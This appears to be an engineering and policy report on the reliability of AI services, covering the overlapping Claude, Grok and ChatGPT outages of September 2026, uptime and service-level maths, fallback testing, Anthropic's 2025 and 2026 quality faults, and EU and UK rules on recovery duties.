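| 6:23 a.m. | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 6:30 a.m. | Grok goes down |
| 7:43 a.m. | A routing error makes ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex unavailable for some users |
| 8:17 a.m. | OpenAI fixes the routing error, but later reports further errors |
| 8:25 a.m. | All Claude models except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have recovered |
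| 9:16 a.m. | The errors on Claude end |
| 9:55 a.m. | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 10:07 a.m. | Grok is back |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, gives the details of Claude's recovery. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) gives the time OpenAI's incident closed.

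Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that OpenAI blamed the routing error, and that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue it didn't describe further. OpenAI later published a write-up on its status page. Many people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Schoon's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026) notes that Google never reported an outage.

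Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected together for 93 minutes, from 7:43 to 9:16. This figure counts ChatGPT as affected throughout, but the routing error itself overlapped with the other two outages for only 34 minutes. The outages were also partial. Anthropic didn't list Sonnet, its mid-priced model, among the affected models, and The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) reports that Sonnet kept working.

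### Did the outages share a cause?

The case for a link is strongest for Claude and Grok, because Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to use the full capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of a second, larger data centre. According to a SpaceX securities filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the two sites. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to run its models for customers, so a failure there could affect those customers within seconds.

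The timing is also consistent with a failure at the shared data centres, since Claude's errors began seven minutes before Grok's. SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" but didn't name Anthropic, and SpaceX has other customers, including Google and the start-up Reflection AI, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI didn't disclose what had failed in Memphis. When WIRED asked, Anthropic didn't attribute its outage to an external source. Claude and Grok do share data centres, and this is the most likely explanation for Claude's outage, but neither company confirmed it that day.

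They wouldn't explain the errors at OpenAI, which isn't among the known customers in Memphis. A shared cloud or network provider could in principle have failed, but CircleID reports that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare showed no major incident at the time. OpenAI does depend on outside providers. On 23 July, it had errors for almost seven hours after network maintenance went wrong at one of its infrastructure providers (OpenAI, 2026). The provider's automatic defences against attacks then disrupted service a second time. A rival that used the same provider in the same region could have gone down as well.

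A failure can also spread when users switch from one service to another. Suppose two services each handle 100,000 requests a minute and have capacity for 120,000. If one fails and 30% of its requests move to the other, the second receives 130,000 and has to reject some. Programs that automatically retry rejected requests then add to the load. The AI Downside, an anonymous blog, suggests that this may have happened on 3 September, but that remains conjecture. OpenAI's trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's, but OpenAI named a routing error as the cause, not a surge in traffic. The machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions "overloaded" errors from Claude, which could have come from a loss of computing capacity as well as from extra users.

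### What a service level agreement pays for

Whether customers can claim compensation for outages like these depends on their service level agreement. Terms differ by provider and price, and many cheaper plans have no agreement. A typical agreement sets a monthly availability target, defines downtime, lists exclusions and offers credits against future bills.

An availability target of 99.5% per calendar month allows 216 minutes of downtime in September, which has 720 hours. Claude's errors lasted 173 minutes, which would be within the target even if every request had failed, provided that nothing else went wrong that month. Grok's 217 minutes would have exceeded the limit by one minute. A target of 99.9% allows only 43 minutes, and both would have missed it by a wide margin.

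The definition of downtime often matters more than the availability target. Many agreements count only requests that end in a server error. According to OpenAI (2026), some requests on 2 June took unusually long to begin producing an answer, and the service wrongly rejected Codex requests with error code 429 ("too many requests"), which normally means that customers have exceeded their own limit. Neither problem would count as downtime under a definition based on server errors, although a user waiting for an answer could reasonably consider the service down. A buyer can close this gap by counting as a failure any valid request that does not receive a complete answer within a stated time.

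Exclusions usually cover planned maintenance, faults in the customer's own network, trial features and events outside the provider's control. The last of these needs careful wording. If it includes failures at the provider's own suppliers, such as the July failure at OpenAI's infrastructure provider, the customer bears much of the risk described in this section. A broad maintenance exclusion might also cover incidents like the one on 19 July, when maintenance in one cloud region left some ChatGPT users unable to load conversations for almost an hour (OpenAI, 2026).

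Service credits are small compared with what an outage costs the customer. If a company pays $20,000 a month and the agreement returns 10% for a missed target, it gets $2,000 off a later bill. If the outage stops fifty employees from working for three hours, at $60 an hour each, the company loses $9,000. The customer usually has to claim the credit by a deadline, and has no right to anything further.

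### Uptime in 2026

Measured uptime depends heavily on who counts and how. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's status page, reports 39 hours and 21 minutes of downtime from 27 January. Availability was 99.35% if the period ends with the last incident listed, on 7 October. The total includes a fault of nearly ten hours that stopped people from starting new threads in a desktop app. That fault was unrelated to the API (the interface through which other companies' programs use the models), and excluding it raises availability to 99.5%.

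Pingoru also publishes the share of hours in which any incident was open, however minor. From April to late October, this was 936 of 4,965 hours, or 19%, with a peak of 54% in June and a low of 1% in August. The same status page can therefore yield an availability figure of 99.5% or 81%. Neither figure measures what a particular customer experienced. OpenAI's *Users in APAC region may face increased error in ChatGPT* (2026) cautions that availability varies with the customer's subscription, model and features in use.

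For Claude, these are six of the longer incidents of the year:

| Date | Duration | Models or course |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 March | 9 h 46 min | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| 16 July | 3 h 45 min | Most errors in the first hour |
| 29 July | 2 h 46 min | Several models |
| 5 August | 7 h 8 min | Several models, including Sonnet 5 |
| 24 August | 2 h 46 min | Several models, including Opus 5 |
| 3 September | 2 h 53 min | Seven models, none of them Sonnet |

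Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) attributes the March incident to a network fault in the company's own infrastructure. The July entries come from Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and Pulsetic (2026). The August entries come from Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026) and another Pulsetic copy.

Together the six lasted 29 hours, two-thirds of the downtime a 99.5% target allows in a year. The two in August lasted 9.9 hours in total. If every request failed during that time, availability for the month was 98.7%, well below 99.5%. If one request in five failed, availability measured by requests was 99.7%, which meets the target. Anthropic's entries don't give the share of requests that failed, so customers who want to know it have to keep their own records.

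### How much a second supplier helps

At 99.5% availability, a supplier is down for about 44 hours a year, and two that fail independently are both down for only 13 minutes. Engineers often model common-cause failures with a factor β, the share of each supplier's downtime that has a common cause. If q is the share of time for which each supplier is down:

both down = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²

| Share with a common cause (β) | Both down per year |
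|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 30% | 13.2 hours |

At 10%, the common cause accounts for all but 11 minutes of the 4.6 hours. Adding a third supplier exposed to the same cause would cut only those 11 minutes, while choosing a second supplier with half as much in common with the first would cut more than two hours. It is hard to find out what suppliers have in common, and The AI Downside argues that customers have no reliable way to check. Anthropic's use of Memphis is public, but a buyer would normally have to ask where each supplier runs its models and require notice when that changes.

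Suppliers can also fail together without sharing any equipment. If engineers install most updates during working hours, when load is also highest, outages will cluster in those hours. If each supplier's 44 hours of annual downtime all fell within 2,000 working hours, the expected overlap would rise from 13 minutes to almost an hour, even if the suppliers were otherwise independent.

The overlap between the three outages on 3 September is weak evidence by itself that they had a common cause. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three suppliers to fail at once, and by the formula, three independent suppliers at 99.5% availability would all be down for about four seconds a year. The overlap lasted 93 minutes, but that includes partial failures, which are far more common than complete ones. OpenAI's API had an incident open in 6% of the hours in September.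 If that were true of all three suppliers all year, chance alone would produce 0.06³ × 8,760 hours, or almost two hours, of triple overlap. The case for a link between Claude and Grok therefore depends on the shared data centres and the seven-minute gap.

If the switch between suppliers fails one time in ten, the 4.6 hours grow to about 8.5. The time taken to switch also adds downtime. With 20 outages a year and five minutes per switch, users lose 100 minutes a year, more than seven times the 13 minutes that the simple calculation gives.

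### A replacement model is not an identical spare

A replacement language model, unlike a spare pump of the same type, may respond differently to the same instructions, and those differences can break a product even when the switch itself succeeds.

Engineers tune a prompt to one model's behavior over months. Given the same prompt, another model might ignore the instruction to quote the product manual, or write three paragraphs where the screen has room for one. The format in which models call tools, such as an order lookup, also varies by supplier, and a program that expects one format may crash on another. Models also differ in what they refuse. In a pharmacy's AI assistant, the main model may answer dosage questions that the replacement declines. An uptime monitor would still record the replacement as available, even though it would be useless to customers asking those questions.

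The help assistant from the start of the report needs separate acceptance tests for its fallback. Suppose its main model gets 93% of the 1,000 graded questions right. The replacement might score 81% with the same prompt and 88% after engineers rewrite the prompt. The company can accept a lower minimum score for a few hours, say 85%, but it has to choose that number before an outage. The tests should also count wrongly refused questions and failed tool calls, and check the four-second limit at 300 questions a minute. A new account often has a low limit on requests, so the second supplier may reject most of the traffic during an outage. The company has to repeat the tests whenever either supplier changes its model.

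Agents are harder to move to another supplier because a task may be half finished. If the first supplier fails just after an agent has issued a refund, the second model may issue it again. To prevent this, the program can give every action a unique number so that the payment system ignores repeats. The program also has to keep its own copy of the conversation, because one supplier generally can't use files and intermediate reasoning held by another.

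Another model from the same supplier is the easiest replacement because it uses the same account and tool format. Switching from Opus 5 to Sonnet would have worked on 3 September, but it would have been less dependable in March and on 5 August, when Sonnet had errors too. A sensible order is to try the same supplier's other model first and then the second supplier.

### Smaller models on the company's own computers

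A model that runs on the company's own hardware doesn't depend on a supplier's data centre or on the internet connection to it. A model with 30 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each takes up 15 gigabytes, plus working memory for the conversations, and fits on a single large graphics card. It usually answers less well than the leading models, so it suits narrow tasks such as answering from a passage that a search has already found. It still depends on the company's power supply, login system and document search. If the search runs in the cloud that has failed, the local model won't receive the passages it needs to answer.

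Capacity is the other constraint, and shorter answers reduce the load. At 300 questions a minute, answers of 200 tokens require 1,000 tokens per second. Leaving aside the time for search and reading the prompt, an answer finishes within four seconds if each token takes at most 20 milliseconds. The example server used earlier to explain batching takes 10 milliseconds per token plus 0.5 for each request in progress, so it can handle 20 requests at once at that speed. This gives exactly 1,000 tokens per second, with no reserve for busy moments. If the company limits fallback answers to 100 tokens, it needs only 500 tokens per second. Each token can then take 40 milliseconds, and at that speed the server can produce 1,500 tokens per second.

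### Rehearsing the switch

Ticong recommends rehearsing for an outage by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Employees should be able to finish the same task with the fallback without requesting access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. A failed rehearsal reveals expired passwords, missing permissions and incompatible software while the main model is still available.

A rehearsal that disconnects the main model tests only the easiest failure. The incidents of 2026 included slow answers, misleading error codes and errors on some models but not others. Engineers can imitate these by delaying a share of the replies or returning code 429, and check that the program still switches to the fallback. They can also send 2% of ordinary traffic to the fallback every day. This keeps the account working and provides fresh data on accuracy, but six questions a minute is too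 few to test capacity, so the company still needs an occasional full switch at a busy time.

The company has to use its own measurements to decide when to switch, because providers' notices can come late. On 24 August, Anthropic posted its first notice 16 minutes after errors began, and on 3 September OpenAI posted its first 15 minutes after the routing error began. A program could switch when more than 20% of requests in the past minute fail or take over eight seconds. It should switch back gradually, for example by moving a tenth of the traffic every few minutes, because a service that has just recovered may fail again if all its customers return at once.

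## Claude's loss of answer quality in August and September 2025

The outages of 3 September 2026 produced errors that suppliers and customers could count. A year earlier, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse without stopping the service. The faults were in the settings and software that ran the trained models, which had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains the causes and why the company took weeks to find them.

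### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September | Not published |
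| | Opus 3 (probably) | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Not published |

From 5 August, the routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests with up to a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers sent many more there, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests, or how much worse the answers were.

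The share of requests understates how many people the fault affected. About 30% of users of the coding agent Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who starts 45 sessions has a 30% chance (1 − 0.992⁴⁵) of at least one bad session. Because routing was "sticky", follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

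The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI processors. An optimization meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might have an obvious syntax error. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) gives the duration for the two Opus models as 56.5 hours.

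The compiler fault had a longer history:

1. For each new token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate. A program keeps the most probable ones, usually until their probabilities add up to 99% or 99.9%, and picks one of them at random.
2. A large model runs on dozens of chips, so ranking all the candidates is slow. Anthropic used a shortcut called "approximate top-k", which should make mistakes only among the least likely candidates.
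3. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some 16-bit calculations to 32 bits. If one step puts the highest probability at 0.4130 and another has rounded it to 0.4121, for example, no candidate matches the maximum. The engineers added a workaround.
4. On 26 August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. But it had also been hiding a separate fault in the shortcut, which at certain batch sizes returned completely wrong candidates.

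The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why availability measures missed the faults

An answer that contains a stray Thai word or comes from the wrong server can still arrive on time and without an error. Anthropic published no availability figures for the three faults, and its status-page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), gives no error rate. But nothing in the company's description suggests that the faults stopped or slowed requests, so the bad answers would have counted as successes under ordinary measures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, on other, visible problems with Claude's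 capacity and reliability in July and August.

The routing fault in Sonnet 4 lasted 30 days before the first fix. Routing mistakes that cause errors get fixed much faster. In June 2025, a wrong rule sent many requests for OpenAI's models to a service that couldn't answer them. Most requests of the affected type failed, and OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) reports that engineers removed the rule after 13 minutes. In July 2026, another routing change overloaded part of the ChatGPT website, and OpenAI reversed it in about 40 minutes. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Claude began to fail, and the first notice came six minutes later, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

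If misrouted requests count as failures, Sonnet 4's availability in August would have been at most 99.3%, below a 99.5% target, and 84% in the worst hour. The monthly figure assumes that traffic was even and the misrouting rate never fell below 0.8%, which means at least 0.7% of the month's requests went to the wrong servers. Counting every misrouted request overstates the harm, because many probably still got a usable answer. A fairer count would include only answers below the quality floor.

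### Why the cause took weeks to find

Users complained from early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then all three faults were active or about to be. They caused different symptoms on different hardware, so no single cause was apparent from the reports. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

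Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems users reported. The company admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, in which scores vary by chance, and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a line of broken code may notice and correct the error before the test ends. Anthropic also releases changes to a small "canary" group of users before everyone else, but this didn't reveal the faults either.

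Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers. Loosening the rules would reduce users' privacy. Fixed test questions avoid the problem because they contain no user data. Engineers can also make voluntary reports more useful. During a similar investigation of OpenAI's coding agent in October 2025, engineers changed the feedback command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

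Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor, from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, and has to check every change on all of them. InfoQ quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether this flexibility is worth the drawbacks for development speed and customers. But the variety also limited the damage. Neither TPU fault affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

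Another critic, Mike Hearn, pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code automatically. He has a good case about the compiler fault. The code that Anthropic wrote to reproduce it gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so an automatic test could compare the two processors' results at many batch sizes without needing graded answers. Such a test wouldn't have found the routing fault, because that fault sent requests to the wrong place.

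### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the help assistant normally answers 90% of questions correctly, and the company wants to detect a fall to 88%. With the 1,000 graded questions from the original requirement, chance moves the score by about one percentage point in either direction. If the company raises an alarm at 884 correct answers or fewer, about 5% of tests will set it off when accuracy is still 90%, and a third of tests will fail to set it off when accuracy has fallen to 88%.

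The number of questions needed is approximately:

n = ((a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is the normal accuracy, 0.90, and p₁ is the reduced accuracy, 0.88. The values of a and b come from the normal distribution and depend on how many false alarms and missed faults the company accepts. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, a is 1.645 and b is 0.842. The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask, that the results are independent, that the grading is correct, and that the normal accuracy is known exactly. If the company has to measure the old version at the same time on different questions, it needs about twice as many questions for each version.

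| False alarms per test | Chance of detecting the fall | Questions, normal accuracy known | Questions per version, both measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1,471 | 3,026 |
| 1% | 90% | 3,105 | 6,370 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4,513 | 9,353 |

A 5% rate of false alarms may be acceptable for a single test before a release, but an hourly test would then raise more than one false alarm a day. The strictest row suits continuous testing better. If each question costs 3 cents to answer and grade, a run costs about $135, and the company has to choose between money and delay:

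| Test frequency | Cost per month | Average time to detection | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $97,500 | 37 minutes | 9 |
| Every 6 hours | $16,200 | 3.7 hours | 1.5 |
| Daily | $4,100 | 15 hours | 0.4 |

These times exclude the time taken to run the test and assume a new random sample for every run. Grading live answers avoids generating extra ones but may be slower. At 300 questions a minute, a 1% sample takes 25 hours to reach 4,500 answers. Grading errors add to the delay. If the grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, the measured fall shrinks from 2 points to 1.8 and the test needs about 7,300 answers.

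A test needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose that, of all the questions in the set, the new version gets 4% wrong that the old one got right, and 2% right that the old one got wrong. About 925 questions are then enough for the standard in the first row, compared with 3,026 per version if the two answer different questions. The company needs a working copy of the old version to run this test, but it should keep one anyway in case it has to switch back.

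An overall average would still have missed the routing fault. If the wrong servers lowered accuracy from 90% to 80% on the 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall to 89.92%. Detecting that drop by the strictest standard in the table would take about 2.7 million questions, compared with about 210 if the affected servers were tested separately. Tibo and colleagues at OpenAI tested each type of hardware separately, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. They also found a bug that made the agent switch languages in mid-sentence. It affected under 0.25% of sessions and was not immediately visible in the main product metrics.

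### Answers that change with the load

The same question can get different answers even when nothing is broken. Many services let customers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token and identical prompts should give identical answers, the answers often differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, attributes differences between a model's answers to the same prompt mainly to batching, the processing of several requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects the fastest way to divide a calculation among a processor's cores. That division determines the order of the additions, which can change the rounded result, as in the code for aircraft computers, so a user's answer can depend on how many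 requests other users are sending. The company also found that repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result, which is evidence against the usual explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

In the main experiment, a model with 235 billion parameters received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two continuations must have been almost equally probable at that point, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change the choice, and the later text diverged further. When the researchers used the same order of additions for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. On a smaller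 model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the fixed order and 26 seconds without it, though the researchers had put little work into making their version fast.

Testers therefore can't treat a changed answer as evidence of a fault. They have to compare the share of correct answers over many questions, which is why the numbers above are so large. A fixed order would let them replay a few requests before and after a routing change and treat any difference as suspicious. It wouldn't help them compare Google's processors with NVIDIA's, because different hardware can still round differently.

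Tests also have to cover busy periods. The compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch size varies with demand, so a test on an idle server could have missed it. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, and its account of the three faults is consistent with that, but load may still have affected how often the compiler fault occurred.

### Detection, rollback and recovery

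With these numbers, a supplier could write a requirement such as:

"Once an hour, the operator sends 210 graded questions, newly drawn from a large pool, to every group of servers that runs the model. If a group gets fewer than 176 right, it immediately receives another 210. If it fails again, the operator takes it out of service and reverses the latest change to its software or settings within 30 minutes, for every model that the change affects. If any group's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the operator must take this step within four hours in 99% of cases. A separate daily test of 4,500 questions checks the whole service for a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%. The incident ends when every affected server has passed the test again, which must happen within 24 hours of detection."

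With 20 groups, the hourly tests would cost about $3,000 a day at 3 cents per question. The immediate repeat keeps false rollbacks to less than one a year. The operator doesn't have to find the cause before acting. Anthropic eventually took this approach with Sonnet 4, reversing the token-selection change even though it couldn't reproduce the compiler fault on that model.

The rollback has to include every affected model. Anthropic reversed that change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September but for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after it noticed user complaints that matched the fault. Reversing the latest change also doesn't always fix the fault. Undoing the load-balancing change of 29 August would have reduced the misrouting but left the original bug in place, so the operator has to keep the servers out of service until they pass testing.

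A specification also needs to define when recovery ends. On 9 September, Anthropic listed the routing incident as resolved, with an end date of 4 September. According to the later post-mortem, the fix reached all of the company's own servers only by 16 September and Amazon's service by 18 September. Measured from the start of the fault, recovery took 30 days if it ended on 4 September and 44 days if it ended on 18 September.

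### The Claude Code faults of 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the servers that customers actually use, and better tools for investigating complaints. Six months later, users again reported that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the company's agent software:

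| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to reduce long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Older reasoning deleted once after an hour's inactivity, to save cost and time | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted it again on every turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation of coding quality fell by 3% |

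The pattern was much like the one in 2025. The changes overlapped and affected different users, so together they looked like a general decline. Internal use and evaluations didn't initially reproduce the problems users reported. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. The length limits had passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the drop in quality.

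The promised changes therefore didn't prevent another long loss of quality, though they may have helped with the kind of fault they were meant for. This time the servers were working correctly, and Anthropic could confirm that immediately, but it doesn't say whether the new production tests made this possible. Such tests could have missed all three changes if they sent questions straight to the model, because the problems were in the software between the user and the model. To catch the deletion bug, a test would have needed to start a session in Claude Code, leave it idle for over an hour and then continue the task.

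Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each task) on a broad set of evaluations. It also promised a waiting period and gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence, and said more employees would use the same version as customers. OpenAI had moved its staff to the public setup of its coding agent during the October 2025 investigation.

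Some users wanted earlier notice as well. InfoQ (2026) quotes one who felt deceived because Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results that used an older one. Anthropic had announced the lower default reasoning effort inside the product, but most users kept it. A customer who records only the model's name can't tell when the system prompt or default effort has changed. The version named in a requirement should therefore include the system prompt, the default effort and the rules for deleting earlier text. A change to any of these should trigger the same tests as a new model.

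## Recovery duties in bank rules and the EU AI Act

Financial regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom require banks to set recovery limits for their services and test whether they can meet them, while most other companies can decide how long an outage or a run of bad answers they will accept. The banking rules apply whatever technology a service uses. The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI in many industries, and its robustness requirement is short and general.

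### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. It aims for backup and restoration with "minimum downtime, limited disruption and loss", but sets no general limit in hours. Each firm sets a recovery time objective and a recovery point objective for each of its functions. The recovery point objective is the longest period of recent data the firm may lose. If it is five minutes and a bank's database fails at noon, the bank must be able to restore everything recorded up to 11:55. Both objectives must reflect how critical the function is and how its failure would affect the market.

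DORA is more definite about preparation:

- **Backup.** All but the smallest firms must keep spare computing capacity. A firm that restores data on its own systems must use ones that are physically and logically separate from the source, and must check the restored data.
- **Testing.** Firms test their continuity and recovery plans "at least yearly", and again after substantive changes to systems behind critical functions. For all but the smallest firms, the tests include cyberattacks and switching to the backup. Some firms must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years.
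- **Exit plans.** A firm needs a way to leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function. The plan must allow for the supplier's failure and for "a deterioration of the quality" of its service. The firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance.
- **Oversight of suppliers.** European supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector and oversee it directly.

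### UK impact tolerances

British rules limit disruption to services rather than to computer systems. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, requires each firm to list its "important business services", whose disruption could threaten the firm or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the "maximum tolerable level of disruption". This must include a length of time and can include other measures, such as a minimum percentage of normal capacity.

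The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects customers, requires a separate tolerance. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm that holds securities for clients judges that a disruption could harm them after six hours and threaten the firm itself after eight, so it plans for the six-hour limit.

An impact tolerance limits each disruption but not how often disruptions occur. A bank with a six-hour tolerance could have a five-hour outage every week without exceeding it, although the service would be available only 97% of the time. The bank therefore also needs an availability target.

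Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, even if they depend on an outside supplier. The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerances, so that boards know where the limits are. It accepts that suspending a service can be better than continuing it, for example when a firm can't trust the underlying data.

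### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the AI Act's text, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The accompanying instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it.

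Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, response time or recovery time, and the word "may" makes a backup optional. Developers could argue that an appropriate level of robustness means anything from recovery within a minute to recovery by the next day.

The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as scoring a person's credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already need safety approval.

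Most systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to comply with Article 15. The exemption doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

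Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that follows an officially recognized standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, a status list from Luxembourg, shows the quality management standard as published in 2026 and the risk management and trustworthiness standards as still in development. The comment period for prEN 18229-2, the draft on accuracy and robustness, closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, the entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). That draft contains high-level requirements for AI systems in general, so it is unlikely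 to set a recovery time for banks. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the outcome of the preceding consultation is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says comments from that consultation will then wait for the next version. A gap that a commenter finds in the robustness standard could therefore remain in the first edition.

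### Requirements for a payment-screening model

Suppose a banking group operates in Dublin and London and handles 500,000 payments a day. A model checks each payment for fraud before the bank releases it. The model holds 2,000 payments a day for 20 human reviewers, who can each review 100. About 100 payments a day are fraudulent, and the model stops 80 of them.

The important business service here is sending payments, and the model is one part of it. The PRA gives a similar example, in which a trade can't go ahead without clearance from the risk department, so the clearance process has to be resilient too. The group's requirements might be:

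| Subject | Requirement | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Longest outage | Customers are never unable to send payments for more than 6 hours | UK impact tolerance |
| Partial disruption | Volume never stays below 90% of normal for more than 12 hours | UK impact tolerance |
| Recovery time | Screening resumes on a fallback within 30 minutes and on a tested model within 24 hours | DORA |
| Data to restore | Every accepted payment, and customer records no more than 5 minutes old | DORA |
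| Minimum quality | The model stops at least 140 of 200 past frauds in an hourly test; otherwise screening counts as failed | The bank's choice, in line with Article 15 |
| Fallback | The previous model version, then fixed rules with human review | DORA; optional under Article 15 |
| Tests | A full switch to each fallback every year and after major changes | DORA and UK rules |
| Evidence | Timed test records, checks of restored data, staffing records and a self-assessment approved by the board | DORA and UK rules |

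Article 15 probably wouldn't bind this model, because Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The bank could still follow the article voluntarily. If it also used the model's scores to decide who gets an overdraft, the article would probably apply from December 2027.

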